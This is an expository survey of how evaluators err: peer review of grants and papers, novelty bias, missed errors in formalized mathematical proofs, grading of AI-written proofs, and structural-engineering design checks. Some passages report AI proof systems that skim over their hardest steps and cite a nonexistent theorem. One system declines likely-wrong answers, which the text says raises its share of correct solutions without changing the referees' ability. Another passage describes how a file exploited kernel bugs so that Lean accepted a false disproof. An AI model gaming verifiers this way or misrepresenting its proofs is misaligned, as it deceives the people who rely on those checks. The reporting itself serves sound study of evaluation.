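| Explanation | Scores as distance from the evaluator grows | Scores as novelty grows | Spread of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Same, or lower if evaluators mark down for risk | Same, or lower if they dislike uncertainty | Wider |
| Private interest | Higher or lower | Same direction as for distance | No clear prediction |
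| Bounded rationality | Higher, if specialists mainly see extra faults | Lower | No clear prediction |
| What the team found | Higher | Lower for the most novel | No detectable change |

Scores rose with a proposal's distance from the evaluator's expertise, and they scattered no more widely for distant or novel proposals than for others. This doesn't fit the idea that unfamiliarity only adds noise, because scores would then scatter more around the same average. It also doesn't fit the idea that evaluators mark down anything they are unsure about, because that would lower the scores of distant proposals as well as novel ones.

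Self-interest could lead an evaluator to favour research close to their own because it brings money and attention to the field, or to mark it down because its author is a competitor. Evaluators favoured proposals close to existing research and marked down those close to their own, whereas the researchers argue that self-interest would have led them to treat both the same way. Scores also changed steadily with distance from the evaluator's own work, although the researchers expected self-interest to produce a distinct reaction to the closest proposals, or to those that were both close and novel. The effect of distance did not vary detectably with the proposal's novelty or the evaluator's seniority or gender.

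Bounded rationality is the idea that people judge with limited knowledge and limited capacity to process it. On this account, specialists notice more about a proposal than outsiders do, mostly faults, because its merits are easier for anyone to see. When a proposal departs from established research, even specialists interpret it with ideas that no longer apply, and so undervalue it.

The researchers conclude that only bounded rationality fits all the results. It fits partly because it has separate mechanisms for distance and novelty. If specialists had given higher scores than outsiders, the same theory could have explained the difference by specialists' ability to notice hidden merits. The experiment is more convincing as evidence against pure noise than as evidence for bounded rationality, because pure noise cannot easily explain why outsiders were more generous.

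Averaging evaluators' scores removes noise but not bias. After the researchers removed the averages for each proposal and evaluator, individual scores still had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. If those remaining errors are independent, averaging 14 scores reduces this to about 0.45. But if all 14 evaluators undervalue a novel proposal by a point, the average is also a point too low. A funder with a fixed budget will then pass over some good unusual proposals for weaker conventional ones, however many evaluators it hires.

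### Whether the scores were wrong

Boudreau and colleagues did not observe the true quality of any proposal, but their result for distance still shows error. The same proposal received different scores depending on who happened to read it, so at least some of those scores were wrong.

It is harder to say whose scores are wrong, though the researchers favour the specialists. Ranking the proposals by the score of each one's closest evaluator, instead of by the whole group's average, moved a proposal by about 32 places out of 150. When the researchers removed some of the noise from the specialists' scores, the two rankings grew further apart among high-quality proposals. They interpret this as a sign that specialists see finer differences, but the evidence is only suggestive without a separate measure of quality.

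Danielle Li's study of grant committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which Boudreau and colleagues discuss, offers better evidence on that point. Committees were more likely to fund proposals that cited their members' work, the opposite of the harshness in the medical school's competition. But their decisions on those proposals also matched a citation-based measure of quality more closely than their decisions on other proposals did. The leniency may arise because NIH reviewers know applicants' names and discuss proposals in a group. The closer match suggests that familiarity improves reviewers' sensitivity, whether it raises or lowers their threshold.

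If specialists are the better judges, outsiders' higher scores mean more false acceptances. Human evaluators may therefore be too lenient with work that is new to them and too strict with work that is new to the whole field. Language models may differ, since Lu and colleagues found that they accepted more wrong answers from solvers that resembled them.

The lower scores for novel proposals do not show error in the same way, because they come from comparing different proposals, and the most novel ideas may really have been worse. Boudreau and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out. They cite Lee Fleming's 2001 study of patents, in which unusual combinations of technologies were less successful on average but more variable, with more breakthroughs. They object that if evaluators were seeing true quality, the scores of novel proposals should also have been more variable. But elsewhere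 in the paper they question whether evaluators can perceive that variability in advance. If evaluators can't, its absence from the scores is weak evidence about whether the average score was right.

Evaluators may also understand an idea correctly and still reject it for its risk. In *Peer review: Risk and risk tolerance* (2022), reviewers scored mock proposals based on written comments, and the researchers varied the weaknesses and risks those comments described. Risks predicted the scores more strongly than strengths did. Whether giving risk this much weight is an error depends on what the funder wants. For example, a funder willing to accept nine failures for one breakthrough should not score a proposal by its chance of failing.

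Carrying out a research idea gives some information about its quality, and in one experiment that did this, the evaluators had been too generous. *The Novelty Problem*, a blog post by Brown, describes research ideas that 79 expert reviewers had scored, some written by language models and some by people. The reviewers rated the models' ideas as more novel. After researchers had spent about a hundred hours carrying out each idea, reviewers' scores for the models' ideas fell by 1.8 points for excitement and 1.9 for effectiveness, while scores for the human ideas fell by less than 0.1. The second scores are still opinions and depend on how well the researchers did the work, but they suggest that an idea can impress experts by being unfamiliar, so novelty need not always lower scores.

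### Finished papers at 49 journals

The results from journals differ from those of the medical school's competition. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, analysed 27,323 manuscripts submitted to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 journals in the physical sciences. They measured novelty by the journals in each paper's reference list. For each pair of journals, they compared how often other papers cited both with how often this would happen if citations were shuffled at random. A paper counts as novel if its most unusual pairs are very rare, and as conventional if its typical pairs are common. A paper can be both if it adds an unusual element to a familiar body of work.

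The most novel fifth of papers had an acceptance rate 5.9 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth, against an average of 32%. The rate for the most conventional fifth was 19.9 points higher than for the least conventional. Papers that combined novelty with conventional elements generally did best.

Novel papers owed their advantage more to editors than to referees. Across all the journals with referee data, referees' recommendations had little relation to novelty, although at the physics journals they were somewhat more favourable to the most novel papers. Editors sent novel papers out for review more often. Among papers whose referees were equally enthusiastic, editors also accepted the most novel fifth more often than the least novel fifth, by 7.0 percentage points overall and 18.1 at *Cell*.

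These results are missing data where false rejections are most likely. The team needed a published version of each paper to calculate its novelty, so the data leave out rejected papers that never appeared elsewhere, which make up about half of all rejected submissions at *Cell*. If the most unusual rejected papers were also the least likely to find another journal, the data exaggerate how well novel papers did. The researchers repeated the analysis on 2,778 *Cell* submissions whose original text they had, and novelty still predicted acceptance. This check addresses changes made during revision, but it doesn't address the missing papers, because these submissions also had published versions.

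Even so, the reviewers for the journals and the grant competition may both be right. Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which evaluators are unbiased and value surprising ideas. By definition, evaluators initially think a surprising idea is unlikely. An applicant can do little to change their minds, whereas the author of a finished paper can show them the results. The same evaluators could therefore score novel proposals low and novel papers high because the papers come with more evidence, without making a systematic mistake in either case.

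Referees may also respond to who the author or applicant is. *Is novel research worth doing?* covers reviews at *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, where reviewers could see the authors' names. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes a comparison of research projects in Japan, in which competitively funded projects were more novel than internally funded ones among high-status scientists but less novel among low-status scientists.

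### What happened to rejected papers

Later citations provide a rough check on rejections. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The journals published 62 of them, and 757 of the rejected ones appeared elsewhere. Papers with better referee reports generally gathered more citations, but the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers.

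Missing all 14 of the most cited papers is less damning than it sounds, because the journals rejected nearly everything. Had they picked their 62 papers at random from the 819 that were eventually published somewhere, they would have missed all 14 about one time in three. The result suggests that they were no better than a lottery at recognizing the most cited papers. Editors rejected 12 of the top 15 (80%) without sending them to referees, and at least one of the journals did the same to 77% of all the manuscripts.

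Siler asked whether the editors were afraid of unconventional research. Citation counts can't settle that, since many of the most cited papers in science describe widely used methods. Godlee, by then the *BMJ*'s editor-in-chief, pointed out that a journal may reject an excellent paper because it is outside its readers' interests. Referees had no say in most of these decisions. The same was true at *Science*, where editors rejected about 80% of submissions before any referee saw them, according to the University of Vermont.

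Other journals did better. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (2018) defined high-impact papers in ecology as the most cited tenth in each journal. These were 23% as likely as other papers to have been rejected earlier by an editor alone, and 41% as likely to have been rejected earlier after review. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found that papers rejected by the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* and later published in other journals averaged 13.7 citations, against 34.4 for papers the journal published. Both results suggest that evaluators can recognize influential work more often than not, but neither study compares novel with conventional work.

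In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) compared novel and conventional published papers. They counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Novel papers were less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years, and they did better in other fields than in their own. They also appeared in journals with a lower Impact Factor, a measure of how often a journal's recent papers are cited. The researchers' summary on Social Science Space puts the difference at 18% for highly novel papers. Moderately novel papers became more likely than conventional ones to be among the most cited only after at least nine years.

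The lower Impact Factors could mean that leading journals wrongly rejected novel papers, or that their authors submitted them to more specialized journals. The data contain no rejections, so they don't show which explanation is right. In Teplitskiy's data, which include rejections, novel papers were more likely to be accepted.

The delay also makes early citations an unreliable check on referees. If a referee and most of the field undervalue a novel paper, it will have few citations two years later, and the referee will appear to have been right. The same problem affects the study by Teplitskiy and colleagues. In their data, novel papers had slightly more citations after one year, but in a smaller sample they had fewer after five, and that result changed with the adjustments. Neither period is long enough to show which rejections were mistakes.

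### Disagreement among reviewers

If unusual work is harder to judge, reviewers might disagree about it more. This worries funders because many rank proposals by average score, which tends to favour proposals that everyone likes. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, start from the view that novel ideas are less likely to earn consistently high ratings.

The two studies that directly measured scientific reviewers found no evidence that novelty increases disagreement. Boudreau and colleagues found no wider scatter in the scores of novel proposals, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found that referees disagreed about equally often at every level of novelty. Outside science, however, Johnson and Proudfoot (2024) studied business pitches on the television programme *Shark Tank*, films at the Sundance festival, abstract art and unusual sandwiches. According to Nautilus,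 people disagreed more about the value of the more novel ones and took the disagreement as a sign of risk. Referees share training and standards that film audiences lack, which may keep their opinions closer together.

Referees can become less accurate even when their level of disagreement stays the same. Those who share outdated assumptions will make the same mistake. Cautious scoring can also hide a loss of sensitivity to quality. Suppose the true quality of papers has a standard deviation of 1 point and each referee's impression of a paper has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A referee who makes the best use of that impression gives it a weight of 0.8 and gives the average quality of papers the remaining 0.2. Different referees' scores for the same paper then have a standard deviation of 0.4. If novelty raises the error to 2 points, the best weight on the impression falls to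 0.2. The standard deviation of the scores is still 0.4, but a paper that is 1 point better now scores only 0.2 points higher on average, instead of 0.8.

Such caution would also bunch the scores of different novel papers together. Boudreau and colleagues found no narrowing in the overall spread of scores, so referees in their competition probably weren't being cautious in this way. Teplitskiy's measure of disagreement would not detect the bunching because it compares only referees of the same paper.

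*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) cites earlier research in which the same person scored identical text differently on different occasions, and was less consistent when the task was more difficult. Judging early research ideas is a difficult task. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) compared published papers with three first-round reviewers and found that one reviewer dissented more often when the criticism was stronger. The sample excludes rejected papers, so it is unlikely to include papers that received three equally hostile reviews.

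Carson and colleagues asked whether funders should favour proposals that reviewers disagree about. They showed 313 biomedical researchers who had received NIH funding the titles of real projects with invented scores from 30 reviewers, and asked them to rank four projects at a time. The researchers mostly chose the projects with the highest average scores, but among projects with similar averages they preferred those with more varied scores. On a 9-point scale, they would accept an average 0.1 points lower in exchange for an extra point of variance. The preference for varied scores was stronger for projects closer to their own field. In a separate experiment, researchers with a smaller budget tended to drop the projects that divided reviewers.

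Using these preferences instead of simple averages would reverse about 5% of funding decisions, or 10% with the preferences of the researchers closest to the topic. The experiment can't show whether the reversals would be improvements, because Carson and colleagues did not compare the choices with how the real projects turned out. They also assigned the scores at random, so projects with divided reviews were no more novel on average than the others.

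## Errors in mathematical proofs that referees missed

When a referee accepts a wrong proof, any reader can demonstrate the mistake by pointing to the step that fails, even decades later. Such mistakes are easier to establish than the wrongful rejection of an unusual grant proposal, because the referee may never learn whether the proposed idea would have worked. Formal proof checking makes the search for failing steps systematic, once somebody has translated the published argument into a language such as Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem among the results that now have a formal proof.

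Formalizing proofs reveals errors that mathematicians made unknowingly, whereas the *BMJ*'s researchers planted the errors in their test papers. But people mostly formalize proofs that journals have accepted, so this method reveals false acceptances and very few false rejections.

Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges, relied on long computer calculations. After several years, a panel of twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify every part. Hales then led a team that completed a formal proof in 2014. The referees admitted that they lacked the capacity to finish checking, rather than reaching a wrong verdict, so neither of the two error rates includes this outcome.

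### The classification of finite simple groups

No panel ever refereed the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the longest proof in mathematics. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the indivisible pieces that make up all finite groups, much as primes make up whole numbers. The classification theorem lists them as infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), an announcement by a company that builds AI for mathematics, puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Scientific American reports that some people think it is closer to 10,000 pages.

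Journals refereed the articles one at a time, so a referee could confirm that an article proved its own theorem without knowing whether the articles together covered every case. In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but one large case, the quasithin groups, depended on an unfinished, unpublished manuscript by Geoffrey Mason. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004. The repair took 1,221 pages, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

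No journal had published a faulty proof of the quasithin case, so no referee had passed one. Specialists misjudged the proof as a whole, which required each of them to trust that someone else had finished the other parts. *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker's history of the project, therefore treats trust and consensus as part of the subject. The gap resembles the delocalized defects in Baum's code reviews, which reviewers could find only by comparing distant parts of the program. Some group theorists responded by rewriting the entire proof, and were partway through when Thomas (2015) reported on their work in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*.

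### What the formalization found

In October 2026 Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents that translated the original proof into about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed many problems in the published arguments, most of them minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. Axiom separately counts 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record that the team had to resolve. It does not say that all 34 involved false claims, and in some cases the team may have avoided an argument because it was unclear or incomplete.

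The most substantial error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification of finite simple groups. 虎嗅网 reports that Walter's 1986 proof uses a claim that fails for PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements. Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is still true. Axiom's team worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to fill the gap, and proved a new theorem in the process.

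The false claim stood for 40 years. Because the theorem is true, using it would never have led to a contradiction, and only a close reading of Walter's argument could have revealed the mistake. People can discover through use that a bridge is weak, and sometimes that a theorem is false, but they can't discover in this way that a true theorem has a bad proof.

Axiom does not say how many claims the original articles contain, so the share of claims affected by the 34 deviations cannot be calculated. The agents' Lean code contains 2.05 million declarations, but these do not correspond one to one with published claims. Pages and papers provide rougher comparisons. Thirty-four deviations in 15,000 pages is one per 440 pages, or one per 290 if the proof has only 10,000. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, count 715 papers and books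 behind the project, while the initial plan for the agents drew on 139. If every deviation came from a different work, they would affect 5% of the larger collection or 24% of the smaller one. There could also be more false claims than these figures suggest, because the agents needed only one valid route to the theorem and may have bypassed errors elsewhere.

The announcement does not report whether the deviations cluster in long or unusual papers. If they cluster in long papers, that may only be because long papers have more pages. At a constant rate of one deviation per 440 pages, a 20-page paper has about a 4% chance of containing at least one, and a 1,200-page work has about a 93% chance. An error rate per page that rose with length would be better evidence that referees check long papers less well. Even then, authors might make more mistakes per page in long arguments while referees catch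 the same share of them.

### Why known errors give no rate

Calculating an error rate requires knowing how many papers were checked. If a careful reviewer found an error in a third of the papers they read, that rate would apply only to those papers, in that person's fields, and it would not separate long papers from short ones or familiar arguments from unfamiliar ones. It would also not be comparable with Axiom's 34, which leave out minor errors.

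In a 2014 essay, Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky described finding a mistake in a key lemma of a 1993 paper, years after several groups had studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work. He concluded that errors survive because mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it is hard to check, comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct.

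On this account, complexity and novelty could have opposite effects on evaluator error. Readers skip the details of arguments that are hard or look familiar, so a strange argument by an unknown author might be read more closely and wrongly accepted less often. Voevodsky was explaining his own experience and did not measure how often readers check proofs, so this is only a plausible mechanism. The episode shows that use by other mathematicians is a poor substitute for checking. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) likewise treats a result's inclusion in the online encyclopedia MathWorld as no evidence of how thoroughly anyone has checked its proof.

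Lists of errors in published mathematics include only the mistakes that somebody found. Readers examine famous theorems more closely than obscure ones, and they have had more time to examine old papers than new ones. Suppose two fields publish the same number of papers and a tenth of the papers in each are wrong. If readers find half of the errors in the first field and a twentieth of those in the second, the list will contain ten times as many errors from the first. A rise in the number of listed errors over time is just as ambiguous, because errors can be found long after referees missed them. Axiom's project added dozens of entries in 2026 for papers that referees had approved decades earlier.

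A fixed batch of proofs gives a better count. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14 others, together just under 5% of the problems. They consider repairs on that scale normal in research mathematics. But four days is very little time to read hundreds of papers, and the count can only grow as people read more of them.

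Establishing a reliable trend would require a random sample of submitted proofs, including short and long, conventional and unusual ones. Researchers would formalize all of them, whether or not anyone suspected an error, and compare the errors in each manuscript with those its referees reported. This would separate how often referees miss errors from how often authors make them. Formalizing so many proofs would once have been far too expensive, but Axiom's agents processed more than 600 pages a day.

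### Referees on AI-written proofs

The First Proof project has published an unusually full record of refereeing. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet made public. The human proofs were at most eight pages long, and the AI systems could use up to twelve. A technical fault left one system without an answer to one problem, so there were 39 solutions.

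Thirty experts, three for each problem, met at Harvard in June 2026 to grade the solutions under code names. At least two of them judged each solution, and the editors combined their recommendations into one of four verdicts. The last column counts the editors' verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | All objections are stylistic | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that an expert could readily correct, or poor citations | 12 |
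| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | No clear way to salvage the approach | 19 |

The editors separated minor from major revisions by asking referees whether they would trust a competent mathematician to make the correction without further review.

The editors' summaries make the referees' recommendations clear for 24 of the 39 solutions. Referees agreed on 22 and differed on two. They differed slightly on a solution to the first problem, which one referee called essentially flawless while another wanted minor revisions, mainly to the wording. They also disagreed about whether to reject a solution to the eighth problem or ask for major revisions. That solution relied on a result that it said was in the literature but was not. The referees thought the result was probably true, but to judge how serious the gap was, they had to spend a long time working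 out how one might prove it.

Referees did not disagree more about novel solutions, but this is hardly evidence either way. The editors singled out problems 3, 5 and 9 for arguments that differed from the human proofs. Five solutions to those problems passed, and referees were unanimous about all five. If the two disagreements had fallen at random among the 24 solutions, there would have been a 62% chance that neither involved any of those five.

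Agreement was also easier here than at most journals. The people who wrote the problems had suggested specialists in exactly the right area, and there was a human proof for comparison. Referees were told to form their own judgments but could ask one another mathematical questions. One referee of the second problem had evidently written the paper whose argument the AI systems had followed, in two cases without citing it. The project had no formal check on the verdicts, so an error that every referee missed would count as agreement.

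The referees' comments are more informative than their level of agreement. The referees repeatedly found that AI solutions explained routine steps in detail and skimmed over the hardest ones. One solution to the ninth problem explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. Another, to the eighth, covered easy material at length but gave only a vague paragraph about standard arguments for the crucial step. A solution to the fourth problem cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem.

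Page counts are therefore a poor measure of how hard these proofs are to judge. Most of their pages contain steps that nobody doubts, so a referee who spread attention evenly would have given most of it to steps that carried little risk. In one solution to the fifth problem, the AI system made its decisive error when it cited a result as if it held everywhere. The result holds only almost everywhere, which allows a negligible set of exceptions. All three referees recommended rejection, but Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the mistake.

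Detail can also make a correct proof harder to check. All three referees accepted one system's argument for the sixth problem as correct, but one found its technical steps so intertwined and poorly motivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". The proofs in this experiment were at most 12 pages long, so it provides no evidence about how well the same referees would have checked a 120-page proof.

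The third batch, in October 2026, used ten new problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that 30 reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade five AI systems. ProofCouncil, an academic system that calls several models, solved nine problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. A system based on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) solved none. OpenAI's entry in the second batch, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, had solved five.

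First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, which makes it easier to tell a wrong proof from a badly written one. Exposition was still weak, and a third of ProofCouncil's responses averaged below zero on it. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct.

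The negative scores gave systems a reason not to answer when they were likely to be wrong. Anthropic's Siege declined five problems and solved three of the other five. If most of the answers it withheld would have been wrong, declining raised the share of correct solutions among those the referees judged, without changing the referees' ability.

The averages do not show whether referees disagree about novel proofs, because two scores of 0.5 have the same average as a 1 and a 0.

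### What formal proof checking leaves to people

Even with a formal proof, somebody has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. One natural way to write the theorem is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will accept the statement as well-formed but will not accept a proof of it. A slip that makes the formal statement easier than the real theorem is more dangerous, because Lean can then certify a valid proof of the wrong statement.

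Checking the statement can itself be a large job. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard library. In the project on the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions that matter take up only about 5,600 of 43.1 million lines, but the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

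The author thinks the best evidence that those definitions are right is that Axiom's agents proved the theorem from them. If a faulty definition had left a real simple group off the list, the classification would be false and nobody could have proved it. The proof is weaker evidence that no definition is too broad, because a list with extra entries is easier to prove complete.

Readers can also assume that a formal proof covers more than it does. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code for about 38 does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a reader might still accept the main result because the paper came with Lean code.

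Proof-checking software can also be wrong. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar's file exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that makes the final check of every proof. It did not contain a number that never reaches 1.

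*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains how the bug worked. Lean lets users define new types of object, including types nested inside others. When the kernel processed certain nested definitions, it dropped any parameters that the definition did not use, and so never checked them. An invalid expression in one of these parameters could lead to a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved, including the negation of Collatz's conjecture. Lean's ordinary input checks would have caught the expression, but the file sent the definition directly to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July, and Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour.

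This failure occurred because the kernel mishandled an unusual construction, which a short proof could exploit as well as a long one. For a program that applies fixed rules, the risk seems to come from rare kinds of input that its programmers did not test, which is closer to novelty than to complexity.

A second checker, the usual safeguard, also failed at first. Kumar's file passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of a different bug. The file was built so that the old nanoda would accept the expression the kernel never inspected. Two evaluators with unrelated weaknesses protect well against accidental errors, but less well against a producer who can search for an input that exploits both weaknesses.

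Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed, and doubts that storing enormous proofs for rechecking is worthwhile. De Moura draws the opposite conclusion, because the attack needed two separate bugs and the one in nanoda was already fixed in the up-to-date version. Both points are fair. Independent checkers may have caught nothing because they are useless, or because kernels have made very few errors for them to catch.

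Lean's developers have since added more checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, provided that standard set theory is. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this proof rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm but not faults in the compiler and other software that run it. A version in a second programming language, Rust, guards against those faults, because the same one is unlikely to occur in both versions.

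Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. Breitner, who supervised the AI models that wrote con-leche, had not seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug unless somebody had asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

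## Checks on engineering designs

An engineer can do the arithmetic for a beam perfectly but assume half the load it will carry, much as a computer can certify a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Design software prevents many arithmetic errors, but someone still has to choose the loads, decide which kinds of failure to guard against, and judge whether the computer model resembles the structure.

### Errors planted in calculations

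In the 1980s, Mark Stewart and Robert Melchers, two civil engineers in Australia, tried to measure how well design checks work. They studied three kinds of check in *Checking Models in Structural Design* (1989). In self-checking, designers go back over their own work. In independent detailed checking, another engineer goes through the calculations. In overview checking, an engineer considers whether the main results are plausible.

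For a 1985 report, *Human Error in Structural Reliability IV*, Stewart and Melchers gave practising structural engineers wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame, with several planted errors. They compared the detection of each error with its size, its effect on the design, and the time the engineer spent checking. The results did not fit the mathematical models of checking that other researchers had proposed. Stewart and Melchers judged those models too simple and suggested alternatives.

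An error's size and its effect on the design can be very different. A misplaced decimal point in a minor load may change the final design very little, while a 20% error in the main load could leave the frame too weak. The misplaced decimal point is easier to see, so a checker can catch most errors and still miss the ones that affect the design most.

The 1989 paper proposed a model for each kind of check, covering error size, available time and the checker's experience. The self-checking data came from engineering students who reassessed their own examination answers. This is a weak substitute for professional practice, since a student who never understood the method will probably miss the mistake when rechecking. Surveys of practising engineers provided the data on the other two kinds. Stewart and Melchers called the data limited and the results preliminary.

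The Australian work does not directly test the effect of complexity or novelty. The engineers in the 1985 survey all checked the same calculations for an ordinary frame, so the survey could not show whether they would have missed a larger share of errors in a longer or less familiar design. Baum and colleagues' code-review experiment did vary the length of the changes. The Australian work is more useful on the size of errors, which studies of code review and refereeing mostly leave out.

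### When a wrong answer looks wrong

Stewart (1992), in *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design*, used a computer to simulate an engineer designing a reinforced concrete beam in 11 steps, such as looking up a value in a table, calculating the beam's depth, and choosing steel bars. The computer repeated the steps many times, introducing errors at random. For calculations, the chance of an error rose in proportion to the number of arithmetical operations, from 1.3% for one to 7.7% for six. Melchers had derived the basic rate from tests on engineering students, and two other research teams had reported a similar pattern.

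At these rates, about a quarter of the designs would contain at least one error before any correction, if the errors are independent. The simulated engineer then reconsidered any result outside "reasonable" limits, and went back further if the first recalculation did not fix the problem. The table gives Stewart's averages as errors per 1,000 designs.

| Type of step | Errors before self-correction | Errors after | Share removed |
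|---|---|---|---|
| Two-operation calculation | 24 | 5 | 79% |
| Three-operation calculation | 38 | 4 | 89% |
| Five-operation calculation | 65 | 12 | 82% |
| Six-operation calculation | 78 | 6 | 93% |
| Reading a chart | 18 | 2 | 88% |
| Looking up values in tables | 50 | 35 | 30% |
| Choosing steel bars from a table | 12 | 12 | 1% |
| All steps | 285 | 76 | 73% |

Longer calculations produced more errors, but self-correction removed at least as large a share of them. It removed 93% of the errors in the six-operation calculation and only 79% in the two-operation one. Errors in looking up tables were much more likely to survive, because the simulated engineer usually picked a neighbouring value, which gave a plausible result. These errors made up 22% of the total before correction and 62% afterwards.

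These percentages come from a simulation in which one rule gives the engineer an unrealistic advantage. The simulated engineer accepted a beam's total depth only if it was within 50% of the depth in an error-free design, which no real engineer has for comparison. An engineer who has designed hundreds of office floors will have a good idea of how deep a beam should be, and so can apply limits close to the simulation's. With an unfamiliar structure, the same engineer may have only a vague expectation and may accept an error that doubles the depth. Novelty could therefore weaken overview checking even when every calculation is short.

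*Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (Hanson, 2006) reports on interviews with 35 structural engineers about how they evaluate their results. Many of their methods involve comparing one approach or result with another. For a routine beam, an engineer can compare the result with a rule of thumb or an earlier project. A new kind of structure may need a second full analysis, which takes much more work.

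A Dutch simulation shows why it matters which errors a check removes. De Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014), in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, modelled the design of a concrete beam in an office building. Without checks, 78% of the designs were free of error. Self-checking raised this to 85%, and a supervisor's check raised it to 89%. The supervisor removed about a quarter of the remaining faulty designs, but the estimated probability of structural failure fell by a factor of three to five because the supervisor caught nearly all the errors that left the beam with very little steel. The thesis behind the paper, *The design of a human reliability assessment method for structural engineering* (de Haan, 2012), gives the reduction as a factor of 2.4 to 4.

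The Dutch model also includes a kind of novelty, but only in the designer's work. It sets the chance of a calculation error at about 0.003% if the task is routine and 2% if the designer must reason from more general knowledge. De Haan and colleagues call these probabilities quite subjective and say they need calibration against real cases. They also expect different results for a more complicated design, because their beam was simple and offered plenty of opportunities for control.

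A later simulation by Ren, Terwel and colleagues, *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Influences on Structural Reliability* (2019), assumes that a checker has an 80% chance of finding any error and a 90% chance of then correcting it, so the checker corrects 72% of errors. Complexity can make the designer more likely to err, but the checker's chance of finding an error stays at 80%. This fixed rate is convenient for estimating the strength of a floor slab, but it amounts to assuming that evaluator error does not grow with complexity.

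That assumption strongly affects how many checks a design needs. *Error Control in Member Design* (1989), another simulation study, found that two separate checks were often enough to prevent nearly all structural failures caused by human error, and that checks worked best at efficiencies between 0.6 and 0.9. If efficiency is the chance of catching an error and the checks are independent, two checks at 0.8 miss 4% of errors. If an unfamiliar design reduced each check's efficiency to 0.4, the pair would miss 36%. They would miss even more if both checkers relied on the same mistaken comparison, much as referees for the *BMJ* tended to notice the same planted errors.

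### What surveys of failures can measure

Surveys of real failures avoid the simulations' assumptions, but they start with cases in which something went wrong. Fraczek's *ACI Survey of Concrete Structure Errors* (1979) collected 275 errors from consulting engineers and government agencies in North America. About three-quarters of the errors came to light when the structure collapsed (39 cases) or had lesser trouble such as cracking, leaking or sagging (172 cases).

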